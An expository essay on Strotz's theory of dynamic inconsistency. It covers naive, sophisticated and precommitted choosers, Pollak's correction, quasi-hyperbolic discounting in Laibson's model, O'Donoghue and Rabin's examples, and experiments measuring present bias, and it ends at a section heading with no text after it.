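# Strotz on dynamic inconsistency: naive, sophisticated and precommitted choosers

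## Strotz's question of 1955: when will a plan still look best later?

Dynamic inconsistency, also called time inconsistency, occurs when the plan that a person thinks best now no longer seems best to them later, although nothing unexpected has happened. For example, a smoker decides on Thursday to quit after the weekend, but on Monday would rather wait another week, despite having learned nothing new about tobacco. Such cases are awkward for the theory of choice, which usually assumes that a person works out the best course of action and then takes it. Working out the best course once is not enough if it changes merely because time passes.

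Robert Strotz, an economist at Northwestern University, put the problem in its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who chooses the best plan of consumption for some years ahead but stays free to reconsider it. He asked whether the plan would still look best in later years if the person's tastes and means turned out exactly as foreseen, and answered that in general it would not. He believed that nobody had analysed the problem before, though he credited three economists with alluding to it: Paul Samuelson in 1937, Friedrich Hayek in *The Pure Theory of Capital* (1941) and Maurice Allais. Samuelson had come close, remarking that a person moving through time is subject to "a sort of perspective phenomenon", in which the view of the future relative to the present moment stays the same but the valuation of any particular year changes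 (quoted in Tyson, *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, 2007).

### Delay and calendar date

In Strotz's model, a person has a fixed stock of a consumption good, K(0), and must spread its use from date 0 to date T. There is no interest and no risk. The absence of risk matters because people have good reason to revise their plans whenever they learn something. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, points out that in a model with random shocks even a fully rational agent has to replan every period. A change of plan is therefore a sign of inconsistency only under certainty.

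Consuming the amount C(t) at date t yields the satisfaction u[C(t), t], and each extra unit adds less than the one before. A discount function λ gives the weight that the person puts now on satisfaction at each later date. Standing at date τ, the person ranks plans by the weighted total

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

with λ(0) = 1, so that present satisfaction counts in full. The integral is a sum over a continuous run of dates, and it includes the past only for convenience, since nobody can now change what they have already consumed.

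Time enters this formula both as the calendar date t and as the delay t − τ. Strotz illustrated the difference with champagne he might drink next September 26. He may give that pleasure a certain weight because the day is many months off, or because it is his birthday. The birthday depends on the calendar date, which enters through u, and it counts for as much in March as on the eve. The delay enters through λ and shrinks as the day approaches, so the weight that depends on it will usually rise. Earlier writers had commonly overlooked this distinction. Strotz observed that they could do so safely because it has no consequences in a theory whose present date never moves. When the present does move, λ shifts forward along the calendar while u stays fixed.

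### Why the plan changes

The derivation starts at date 0. Write u_C(t) for the extra satisfaction that one more unit would bring at date t. In the best plan this marginal utility, multiplied by the weight of its date, is the same at every date:

λ(t) · u_C(t) = constant.

If the product were higher in one year than in another, the person could raise the total by shifting a little consumption to the year with the higher product.

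Now let the person reach date τ with whatever remains of the stock and choose afresh. The same reasoning applies, except that delays now run from τ:

λ(t − τ) · u_C(t) = constant.

The two constants may differ. But if the old plan is to satisfy both conditions, then λ(t) divided by λ(t − τ) has to be the same number for every date t still to come. Setting t = τ shows which number it is, namely λ(τ), because λ(0) = 1. Hence

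λ(t) = λ(τ) · λ(t − τ).

In words, the weight on a delay of five years must equal the weight on two years times the weight on three, and likewise for every other way of cutting up a delay. Among continuous, positive discount functions only the powers do this:

λ(t) = k^t.

Strotz derived the result from the requirement that the growth rate of λ be constant, and called it the "harmony case". It is usually called exponential discounting, because each further unit of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a division between those two years that was best in 1956 is still best a year later. The constant k describes the person's own weights, and Strotz warned against confusing his condition with the textbook rule about discounting at the market rate of interest.

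Strotz showed that his result still holds when u depends on many goods at once and on past or future consumption, and when the constraints are as complicated as one likes. It requires that the date of decision affect the problem only by shifting λ forward and making past consumption a given.

For example, suppose a person has 100 units to consume over three periods and has logarithmic utility, so the marginal utility of C units is 1/C. Equalising weight times marginal utility then means consuming in proportion to the weights. If the weights are 1 for the present and ½ for each of the next two periods, the first plan is 50, 25, 25. When the second period arrives, it is the present and has weight 1, while the third period, now one step away, still has weight ½. The person therefore divides the remaining 50 units two to one, into 33.3 and 16.7.

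| Weights on delays of 0, 1 and 2 periods | Plan made in period one | Division of the remainder in period two |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, ½ | 50, 25, 25 | 33.3, 16.7 |
| 1, ½, ¼ | 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 | 28.6, 14.3 |
| 1, 1/10, 1/100 | 90.1, 9.0, 0.9 | 9.0, 0.9 |

In the first row, the person gave periods two and three equal weight when drawing up the plan because both were "later". Once period two arrives, it is "now" and counts for more than period three, so the plan no longer looks best. In the second row, each period of delay halves the weight, and the plan still looks best later. The person in the third row is so impatient that they eat nine tenths of the stock at once and leave almost nothing for the end, but they are still consistent. Strotz's theorem concerns only whether people are consistent, which is separate from how impatient they are.

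Economists use the term "self" for the person as decision-maker at one date, with the preferences held at that date. The revision in the top row is a loss by the first self's standards, because that self would have given up almost 3 of its 50 units to have the planned 25 and 25 carried out. Strotz called someone who fails to foresee such revisions, and so keeps replanning, a "spendthrift". Such a person is now called a naive chooser, and someone who does foresee the revisions is called a sophisticated chooser. Tyson credits both terms to Robert Pollak's 1968 article. If a naive chooser reconsiders continuously, each plan is followed only for an instant, and the path of consumption is made up of the first moments of successive plans.

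### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on a discount function that depends only on the delay. Strotz called the dependence on delay crucial in his introduction, and in a footnote he set aside weights in which delay and calendar date interact. Many later writers repeated his conclusion without this condition. Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, says this omission led to the common belief that every departure from exponential discounting makes a person inconsistent.

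Suppose instead that the weight may depend on both dates in any way at all. Let t now stand for the date of decision and s for the date of consumption, as in Tyson's paper, and write D(s, t) for the weight, with D(t, t) = 1. Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*, found the condition for consistency in this wider class, and Tyson restates it with a proof. Plans made at different dates coincide exactly when there is some function σ for which

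D(s, t) = σ(s) / σ(t).

One direction is immediate, because at date t the weight on every future date s is divided by the same positive number, σ(t), which does not affect the ranking of plans. The remaining factor, σ(s), depends only on the calendar date s, so it stays the same as t advances.

Conversely, suppose that plans made at date 0 and at date t always coincide. Then the relative weight of any two dates from t onward must be the same from both standpoints. The ratio of the weight on date s to the weight on date t is D(s, t) to 1 when seen from t, and D(s, 0) to D(t, 0) when seen from 0. Equating the two gives D(s, t) = D(s, 0)/D(t, 0), which is the required form with σ(s) = D(s, 0). Exponential discounting is the case σ(s) = k^s, where the quotient reduces to k^(s − t), and it is the only case in which the weight depends on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent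 Discounting*, proved the counterpart for learning agents that act step by step in an arbitrary environment. Such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights at each later step are a fixed multiple of its weights at the first step.

The wider class contains some surprising members. Take

D(s, t) = (1 + t) / (1 + s),

a plainer relative of the weights that Strulik uses. He raises a fraction of this kind to a power greater than 1, which keeps the total finite over an endless future; a period that stops at date T does not need that. From date 0 the weights on dates 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼. This is a hyperbola, steep at first and then ever flatter, and it is the shape that the literature usually associates with broken plans. Yet the function has the form σ(s)/σ(t), so the plans hold.

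The discount function (1 + t)/(1 + s) gives the same weights at date 0 as the hyperbola in delay, 1/(1 + s − t). With logarithmic utility and 100 units for three periods, both lead to the same first plan of 54.5, 27.3 and 18.2. One period later, 45.5 units remain. Under (1 + t)/(1 + s), the two remaining dates have weights 1 and ⅔, and the person divides the remainder into 27.3 and 18.2, as planned. Under the hyperbola in delay, the weights are 1 and ½, and the division becomes 30.3 and 15.2. The two people's choices and statements at date 0 could not distinguish them, so an experimenter who wants to detect inconsistency has to ask again later.

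Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, concludes that whether a plan holds depends on whether the discount weights belong to dates or to distances from the present, not on the shape of the function. He imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter in 2008, discounting at 10 per cent a year up to 2015 and at 5 per cent for the following decade, because he expects her to become less impatient. The plan holds even though the rate varies, because in 2014 he would still apply 5 per cent to the year after 2015. The plan would break down only if, each year, he applied 10 per cent to the next seven years.

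### The assumption that does the work

Consistency without exponential weights requires giving something else up. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, specifies what by separating three properties that economists had tended to conflate. They are easiest to see with payments of $100 and $110, where the larger always comes a week after the smaller.

- *Stationarity* concerns choices made on a single day. If you prefer $110 in a week to $100 now, you also prefer $110 in five weeks to $100 in four.
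- *Time invariance* compares the same question on different days. If you prefer $110 in a week to $100 now, you will have that preference again when somebody offers you the choice four weeks later.
- *Time consistency* follows one pair of payments through time. If today you prefer $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, you will still prefer the $110 when the fourth week comes.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and consistency imply the third. Millner and Heal (2018) make the same observation for whole streams of consumption. If the weights depend only on delay and u is the same function at every date, time invariance holds. Consistency then requires stationarity, and with a discounted sum of satisfactions, only exponential discounting is stationary. Halevy remarks that most of the literature had assumed time invariance without stating it.

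Under the function (1 + t)/(1 + s), the discount for a given delay depends on the date of choosing. At date 0 the person values satisfaction one period ahead at half of present satisfaction, at date 1 at two thirds, and at date 2 at three quarters. The person becomes more patient with age, at exactly the rate needed to keep to the original plan. A natural case with the same structure is uncertainty about how long one will live, to which Burness applied his result. If the only reason to discount is that one may be dead, the weight on date s is the probability of being alive then, given that one is alive at t. Suppose that of 100 people aged 70, 80 reach the age of 80 and 40 reach 90. At 70, a person gives the two later ages weights of 0.8 and 0.4. At 80, the weights are 1 and 0.5. The ratio stays the same, as it would under any other mortality table, so this person keeps to the plan even though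 the risk of death varies with age.

None of this refutes Strotz, because his u already depends on the calendar date and can absorb the separable weights. In (1 + t)/(1 + s), the factor 1 + t multiplies the entire total, so it affects no choice. Without it, the person weights satisfaction at date s by 1/(1 + s), whatever today's date is, and does not discount for delay. This combines the birthday champagne example with a harmony case in which k = 1. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential form in Strotz's theorem a mathematical artefact, because when u can vary by date, a consistent person's preferences can always be rewritten without the exponential.

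The separable hyperbola also does little to explain the smoker's behavior. It is steep near date 0 and flattens from then on, so it describes a single impatient stretch on the calendar. The theorem applies in full to someone who treats today as special every day, because that person's weights move with the present. Strotz thought this was normal. He saw no reason why people's weights should happen to fall by a constant proportion, and he supposed that most of us are born overvaluing near satisfactions relative to distant ones. A person who notices this tendency can try to bind their later selves, or can settle for the best plan that they will actually carry out.

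## Precommitment and consistent planning: Strotz's two remedies and Pollak's correction

The spendthrift uses neither remedy because they never notice the problem. Strotz associated them with the familiar sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next ...". In January, the spendthrift decides to save from February onward, and in February, from March. Each resolution is sincere, but at no date would they have chosen the path that results. Blackorby and colleagues, whom Tyson quotes, wrote in 1973 that with hindsight such behavior "makes no sense from any point of view". If the weights rose with delay instead of falling, the same mechanism would produce a miser, who saves for a purchase and keeps postponing it.

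Strotz expected to find most spendthrifts among the poor, and pointed to pay-day sprees and to homes overheated whenever there was money for coal. This is weak evidence, because the writers he took these descriptions from blamed the anxiety that comes with a low and irregular income, and nothing in his examples favors his explanation over theirs.

### Binding the later selves

A person who foresees that they will revise their plan can remove the later options or attach a penalty to them. Strotz called this precommitment and gave everyday examples. Christmas Clubs, in which people saved through the year for December, paid too little interest to explain their popularity. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Some actors hired firms to manage their money. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people",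 with marriage as a possible exception. Precommitment is only necessary for people who would later want to escape it, so he expected them to regret it, at least for a moment.

Strotz worried about commitments that bring a satisfaction forward and leave the sacrifice for later. The US Army used to offer volunteers a furlough that started on the day they enlisted, which Strotz thought was meant to attract people who wanted the security of army life, but not immediately. Buying on credit also binds later selves, who have to pay for a pleasure enjoyed now. A commitment that starts later, such as a contract to save from the year after next, only divides resources among distant dates, where the discount function is fairly flat. Strotz would therefore have let a man settle in 1955 how to divide his means between 1960 and 1970.

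In a model without risk, the self who can precommit always prefers to do so, so it is puzzling that people don't do it more often. Strotz answered that people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and are willing to give something up to keep their options open. A teacher whose salary is spread over twelve months, for example, can't use the summer's pay to fix a roof that leaks in October. This explanation is plausible, but spendthrifts don't precommit either, so precommitment could equally be rare because few people foresee that they will revise their plans.

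### Strotz's consistent plan

Someone who cannot bind their later selves has to "find the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz called this consistent planning, and he offered a formula for it. Take the slope of the true discount function λ at delay zero, and replace λ by the exponential that has the same slope there:

k = e^(λ′(0)).

Strotz then chooses the best plan under the weights k^t. By his theorem, a person with exponential weights keeps to such a plan. The discount function λ affects the plan only through how fast it falls at the present moment.

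Strotz reasonably assumed that at each date τ the person controls consumption only during a short interval, and later selves control the rest. But he also fixed total consumption within the interval at whatever the rest of the plan leaves over, so the self at τ can only move consumption around within the interval. As the interval shrinks, the best rearrangement depends only on the slope of λ at zero. The chooser never decides how much to consume and how much to leave to later selves, even though that decision was the source of the inconsistency.

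Suppose that λ(s) = 1/(1 + s), utility is logarithmic, and a stock K has to last for 10 units of time. The slope at zero is −1, so Strotz's rule starts by consuming at a rate of about 1.00K per unit of time, and only 37 per cent of the stock is left after one unit. Would the self at date 0 carry this out? At that rate, one more unit consumed now brings a marginal utility of 1/K. One more unit left behind raises consumption at every later date by the proportion 1/K, provided that later selves consume fixed shares of what they inherit. The present self values this at 1/K times the sum of its weights:

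(1/K) · ∫₀¹⁰ ds/(1 + s) = ln 11 / K ≈ 2.40/K.

Even the impatient present self values saving more than twice as much as consuming, so it will depart from the plan. The two values are equal when consumption starts at K/ln 11, or about 0.42K. On the corrected path, 65 per cent of the stock remains after one unit of time.

Strotz had seen the alternative and discussed it in a footnote on discrete periods. There he distinguished a person who chooses consumption one period at a time from one who chooses a total for two periods and divides it between them. He said only the two-period version matched his continuous model. The period-by-period version seemed to him "more complex and less fruitful in its implications", and he added that his work on it was unfinished.

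The error also undermined Strotz's account of thrift. He supposed that parents and social pressure teach people to replace their inborn weights with the matching exponential ones, and he used this to justify discounting at a constant rate. If the formula is wrong, a person who merely foresees their revisions has no reason to discount at that rate.

### Pollak's correction

Pollak corrected Strotz in his 1968 article, *Consistent Planning*. Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* describes Pollak's procedure, which lets the person reconsider at a finite number of dates and works backward from the last. For each stock that might remain, the self at that date chooses the best plan. The self one date earlier chooses only among plans that end as the later self will in fact act. Repeating this step back to date 0 gives a plan that every self will carry out. Pollak then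 let the number of dates grow without limit, assuming that the plans converge.

The earlier example of 100 units, logarithmic utility and weights 1, ½, ½ shows the method at work. The last self consumes everything it receives. The self in period two gives itself two thirds of any inheritance W and leaves one third. The first self therefore values leaving W at

½ ln(⅔W) + ½ ln(⅓W) = ln W + ½ ln(2/9).

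A naive chooser expects an even division and values it at

½ ln(½W) + ½ ln(½W) = ln W + ln ½.

The two expressions differ by a constant, which doesn't affect how much to leave for later. Both choosers therefore consume 50, 33.3 and 16.7 over the three periods, but only the naive chooser is surprised in period two.

Pollak proved that the naive and sophisticated paths coincide under logarithmic utility, whatever the discount function. The logarithm turns the later selves' shares into additive constants at every step, as it does here. This result refutes Strotz's formula, because in the ten-unit example the naive path starts at K/ln 11, so the sophisticated path must start there too, but Strotz's starts at K. According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

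Encarnacion objected that Pollak restricts what later selves may choose, which is a kind of precommitment. But the restriction only describes what those selves will want to do and doesn't bind them. His own proposal keeps Strotz's idea of adopting an exponential, but picks the one with the same total weight over the whole period as the true discount function. In the ten-unit example, this gives a rate of about 0.41 and initial consumption of 0.42K, the same as Pollak's. Halfway through, however, his plan calls for consuming 0.47 of the remaining stock per unit of time, while a self who still has the original weights would choose 1/ln 6, or 0.56. The person will therefore keep to the plan only if they have actually acquired the new weights, in which case they no longer have an inconsistency to solve.

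The agreement between naive and sophisticated choice under logarithmic utility also limits what an observer can learn from consumption. A person with fixed weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ on the three dates would plan to consume 50, 33.3 and 16.7 from the beginning and stick to it. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a path "effectively consistent" when naive and sophisticated choice agree on it and some unchanging set of preferences would also produce it. They show that such paths can also occur with some other utility functions.

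### When foresight changes the path

With other utility functions the paths usually differ. If the 100 units and the weights 1, ½, ½ stay the same but the satisfaction from C units is √C, marginal utility falls more slowly, and the best division is in proportion to the squares of the weights. The first self would like 66.7, 16.7, 16.7. The self in period two, with weights 1 and ½, will consume four fifths of whatever it inherits. A sophisticated first self values leaving W units to the later selves at ½√(0.8W) + ½√(0.2W), or about 0.671√W, and uses that value to choose its own consumption.

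| Chooser | Period one | Period two | Period three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Naive | 66.7 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Sophisticated | 69.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 |

The sophisticated chooser consumes more at once, since the next self would misuse part of anything left. By the first self's weights, moving from the naive to the sophisticated path is worth about 0.06 extra units of stock, while the power to precommit would be worth a further 3.3 units. Foresight without a way to commit therefore accomplishes little here, and it leaves the later selves with 31.0 units between them instead of 33.3. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, a survey of time inconsistency, warn against ranking the types of chooser at all, since there is no common standard for comparing them.

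One might expect foresight to make an impatient person save more, or, after this example, less. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, found that the answer does not depend on the discount weights. They considered utility functions of the form

u(C) = C^(1−θ) / (1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that marginal utility falls faster. The square root corresponds to θ = ½ and the logarithm to θ = 1. If plans are inconsistent and enough periods remain for foresight to matter, the sophisticated chooser saves a larger fraction of wealth than the naive one when θ is above 1, and a smaller fraction when θ is below 1.

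The reason is that the value of leaving an inheritance W, which for these functions is A · W^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), depends through A on how later selves will divide W. A naive chooser computes A from the division they would like, while a sophisticated chooser uses the division that will occur, which is worse by the present self's weights. When θ is below 1, utility is positive, so a worse division means a smaller A. An extra unit left behind is then worth less, and the sophisticated chooser consumes more today. When θ is above 1, utility is negative, so a worse division means a larger A. An extra unit is then worth more because it relieves the shortage that later selves will create, and the sophisticated chooser consumes less today. These results hold whether later selves spend too early or too late, since both make the division worse.

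With θ = 2 and the same weights and stock, the naive chooser consumes 41.4 units in period one and the sophisticated chooser 41.1. Groneck and colleagues were interested in public policy. If foresight reliably raised saving, campaigns to make people aware of their inconsistency could supplement financial incentives, but their theorem implies that such campaigns could also lower saving. The theorem requires that people consume a share of their wealth that does not depend on how much they have, and it fails once the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing.

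### A game between selves

Pollak's procedure treats the selves as players who move in turn. A sophisticated plan is an equilibrium of their game: no self can do better by departing from it, given how the later selves will respond. The players need not belong to one person. In Phelps and Pollak (1968), *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, they are successive generations. Each generation ranks streams of consumption by

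u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + ...],

with β below 1. The weights are thus 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, a pattern now known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The factor δ applies to each further generation, and β makes one extra cut between the living and everyone after them. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) trace that cut to parents' imperfect altruism towards their children. The weights 1, ½, ½ in the examples are the case β = ½, δ = 1.

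Phelps and Pollak found that the generations save inefficiently little. Suppose that utility is logarithmic, wealth grows in proportion to what each generation leaves, generations continue without end, and β = ½ and δ = 0.9. In equilibrium each generation consumes the fraction (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ) of its wealth, about 18 per cent, and passes on 82 per cent. Yet every generation would prefer all of them, including itself, to pass on 89 per cent. It would give up some consumption in return for thriftier descendants, whose saving it values without the extra discount β, but it has no way to arrange this exchange. If it saves more on its own, its successors still pass on 82 per cent, and its sacrifice is not worthwhile.

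An equilibrium may also fail to exist. Suppose a later self invests an inheritance above 10 units, squanders one below 10, and is indifferent at exactly 10. An earlier self who wants to leave just enough to get the investment made may have no best choice, because there is no smallest amount above 10. The problem goes away if the later self breaks the tie as the earlier self wishes. But several earlier selves may want different things, and a rule that depends only on the size of the stock may then be unable to satisfy them all. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari constructed a game with a finite number of periods that has no equilibrium in rules of this kind. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, connect the difficulty with continuously variable consumption and show that it can arise once there are more than three periods.

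There are two known ways to ensure that an equilibrium exists. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gave conditions under which one exists, using rules that may depend on past choices as well as the remaining stock. Bernheim and Ray's *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (1986) kept to rules based on the current stock and restored existence in finite problems by making production uncertain. When chance affects how much stock the next self receives, an earlier self can no longer choose the exact level at which its successor's choice jumps.

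A further difficulty is that Strotz worked in continuous time, where there is always another self between any two, so no self has an immediate successor to reason back from. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, let each self control a short stretch of time and then shrink the stretch towards zero. A plan is an equilibrium if no self can gain by changing its consumption during its own stretch while later selves follow the plan's rule. This is close to Strotz's construction, except that a self can now change the total it consumes, and therefore the stock it leaves to later selves. Ekeland and Lazrak present their result as an answer to Pollak's criticism.

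They then applied the method to an economy whose government is more patient than its citizens, and found a continuum of equilibria. The capital stock can settle at any level within a certain range, depending on what each government expects its successors to do. The problem has no final date, so there is no last self whose choice would determine these expectations. Vieille and Weibull, whose work Hernández and Possamaï (2021) summarise in *Me, myself and I*, showed that problems with an endless horizon and non-exponential weights typically have multiple solutions.

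Strotz's instruction to pick the best plan that one will actually follow is therefore incomplete. When many plans would be followed if everyone expected them, the present self may pick its favorite, but a later self can reopen the choice and pick another. For this reason, Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argued that a solution must pass a stricter test than ordinary equilibrium. Ekeland and Lazrak apply such a test by requiring that successive governments have no reason to renegotiate. This requirement selects the equilibrium with the highest long-run capital stock.

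## Laibson's model and the tests of whether people foresee their own choices

Until the 1990s, economists mostly treated consistent planning as a problem in pure theory. Laibson applied it to household saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). He took the idea that people will pay to bind their later selves from Strotz, and turned to psychology for the shape of the discount function. George Ainslie, a psychologist, had surveyed experiments on animals and people and found their discounting roughly hyperbolic.

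A true hyperbola is hard to calculate with, so Laibson replaced it with Phelps and Pollak's weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, which he named quasi-hyperbolic. Ainslie's survey put the discount rate over one year at a third or more. Laibson inferred from this that β is below about two thirds if δ is close to 1.

### Illiquid wealth as commitment

Laibson's consumers are sophisticated, and they hold wealth in two assets that earn the same return. They can spend the liquid asset at once, but they have to start selling the illiquid one a period before the money arrives, and borrowing against it takes as long. Each self consumes out of its wages and liquid savings, then divides the rest between the two assets, so it can decide how much cash the next self will have.

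In the earlier example of 100 units, logarithmic utility and weights 1, ½, ½, the first self wanted to consume 50, 25, 25 but could only achieve 50, 33.3, 16.7. With Laibson's two assets, it can consume 50, leave 25 in cash and lock up the other 25. The second self would like to consume 33.3 but has only 25 to spend, because if it sells the locked-up asset, the money arrives in period three. It therefore consumes 25 and leaves 25 for period three, as the first self wanted.

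Wages weaken this control, because an earlier self cannot withhold them. Suppose the person starts with 70 units and will earn the other 30 in period two. The first self now leaves the second self no cash, but the second self still spends its whole wage. The best spending plan the first self can achieve is 46.7, 30 and 23.3 over the three periods. Laibson used this mechanism to explain why household spending follows predictable swings in income even when people have savings that could smooth their spending. In his numerical example, a foreseeable 1 per cent change in wages is accompanied by a change of about 0.4 per cent in consumption, even though the consumer is wealthy.

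Laibson avoided the problem of missing equilibria by limiting how much wages can vary. With logarithmic utility and an interest rate that just offsets δ, the game has exactly one equilibrium if the highest wage is no more than 1/β times the lowest.

### The cost of instant credit

A self that sells some of the illiquid asset cannot spend the proceeds itself. It weighs only the next period against later ones, and β reduces the weight on all of them equally. β therefore has no effect on how much capital the economy accumulates in the long run. This changes if people can borrow against their illiquid wealth immediately, since all their wealth is then effectively liquid and the commitment disappears.

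To see how much this matters, Laibson took an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year, with an interest rate of 4.0 per cent and capital worth 3.00 times annual output. After the arrival of instant credit, the new interest factor R has to satisfy

1.04 = βR + (1 − β)e^0.02.

For β = 0.6 this gives R = 1.053, so the interest rate rises to 5.3 per cent. Capital also loses 8 per cent of its value each year, so it must earn 13.3 per cent in total. Since its earnings make up 36 per cent of output, the ratio of capital to output falls to 0.36/0.133, or 2.70.

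The consumer would need a single payment worth 9.0 per cent of a period's output to accept instant credit. The present self likes being able to spend more, but instant credit lets every later self spend more too. The required payment is 1.6 per cent of output at β = 0.8 and 29.5 per cent at β = 0.4. If β is close enough to zero, the present self welcomes instant credit because it can spend nearly everything now.

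These figures show how large the effect would be if the model were right, but they don't test whether it is. Laibson pointed out that US personal saving averaged 7.3 per cent of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 per cent over the following decade, while the share of families with credit cards rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1989. The timing fits the model, but much else changed in those years. He also acknowledged that the model leaves out emergencies, when ready credit would be valuable.

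Laibson listed four weaknesses of the model. First, his consumers never spend less than they earn in wages, so it is unclear how they became wealthy. Second, they empty their bank accounts every period, which most people don't do, though he thought adding unpredictable needs for cash would solve this. Third, the model omits willpower and personal rules. Fourth, it omits social commitments such as marriage, work and friendship.

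A more basic doubt is whether savers have the foresight that the model requires. Laibson called it "standard practice" to model a consumer as a series of selves playing a game, and cited Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman. Tyson objects that those economists were repairing Strotz's theory and never asked whether sophisticated choosers were a good model of real savers. He thinks the assumption became standard practice "simply by being described as such". He is also not convinced that illiquid wealth is a sign of foresight, since people have other reasons to buy a house, and a tax-favored pension may exist more because a government wants people to save than because they want to be bound.

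### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two assumptions directly in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They call preferences with β below 1 "present-biased". In their main example, a cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. You have β = ½ and δ = 1, so you count anything later at half its value.

Suppose first that you must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report's reward comes later and doesn't depend on when you write it. A consistent person misses the first film, which is worth 3. A naive chooser compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. The following week they compare 5 with half of 8, and a week later 8 with half of 13, so they wait each time and miss the best film.

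A sophisticated chooser reasons backward. On the third Saturday they would put off the report, because missing that day's film counts as 8 and missing the fourth counts as only 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the fourth film, so they would write the report on the second Saturday and lose 5 instead of 6.5. Knowing this, they can safely see the first film, because missing the second counts as only 2.5.

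Suppose instead that you have a ticket for just one film. A consistent person waits for the last. The naive chooser plans to do the same, but on the third Saturday prefers 8 now to half of 13. The sophisticated chooser foresees this choice, and so knows that on the second Saturday they would take 5 over half of 8. They therefore see the worst film on the first Saturday, because they prefer 3 now to half of 5.

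| Chooser | Film missed for the report | Film seen with one ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | First (3) | Fourth (13) |
| Sophisticated | Second (5) | First (3) |
| Naive | Fourth (13) | Third (8) |

O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that in problems of this kind the sophisticated chooser never acts later than the naive one, because anyone who expects to misbehave later sees less point in waiting. Judged from a long-run standpoint that gives every date equal weight, foresight never hurts when the unpleasant part comes first. When the reward comes first it often does, though acting early can also save a person from a worse temptation later. Even a β just below 1 can do a lot of harm if the decision comes up many times. A naive chooser can put off an unpleasant task again and again, while a sophisticated one can give in early because they expect to give in eventually.

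Foresight can even make a present-biased person act earlier than a consistent one. Suppose a paper is worth 12 if you write it on Friday night and 18 if you write it on Saturday or Sunday, but writing it means missing sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. A consistent person writes it on Saturday. A sophisticated chooser with β = ½ knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. Doing a task promptly is therefore not proof that a person has no present bias.

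Most people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. A partially naive chooser knows that their later selves will be present-biased but underestimates by how much. They expect their later selves to act on a β higher than the true one. This expected value is usually written β̃. The ratio (1 − β̃)/(1 − β) measures how much of the bias they recognise, from 0 for a naive chooser to 1 for a sophisticated one.

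People who recognise most of their bias can still act like naive choosers. In the report example, someone with β = ½ who expects a later β of 0.65 recognises 70 per cent of the bias. On the second Saturday they predict that they will write the report on the third, since 8 is less than 0.65 × 13. They wait, but on the third Saturday they put it off again, and so they miss the best film. If they had expected a later β of 0.6, they would have behaved like the sophisticated chooser.

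### Measuring inconsistency and foresight

Halevy tested his three properties on economics students in Vancouver. In the first session, they chose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, once with the $100 available immediately and once with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later, he asked them again about the second pair of dates. Of the 117 students he analysed, 56 made consistent choices. The usual experiment, with all its questions on one day, would have misclassified many of the students, because 15 of the consistent ones had violated stationarity and 25 of the 61 inconsistent ones had satisfied it.

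Present bias predicts a shift toward the earlier payment, but only 37 of the 61 had shifted that way. Eighteen of those 37 took every immediate payment on at least one list, which suggests that some were short of cash. Money is a doubtful measure in any case, because people needn't spend it on the day they receive it.

Augenblick and Rabin, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), measured present bias in choices about work. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. They also predicted how much work they would choose when the time came. By Augenblick and Rabin's individual estimates, participants recognised only 9–18 per cent of their bias.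 A participant with the average β would therefore expect a later β of 0.97 or 0.98, which is close to complete naivety.

Other experiments with work have given different results. In *Task completion without commitment* (2024), 50 of 82 participants were consistent in every test, and 29 of those 50 always did the task on the first day when they could, however much more effort it took. Quasi-hyperbolic weights fit this pattern only if β is above 1, which is the opposite of present bias.

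Some of the disagreement may come from how experimenters carry out participants' choices. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. Many experimenters, including Halevy, carry out only one randomly drawn choice, so their results may understate how strongly people favor the present.

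### Does taking up commitment show foresight?

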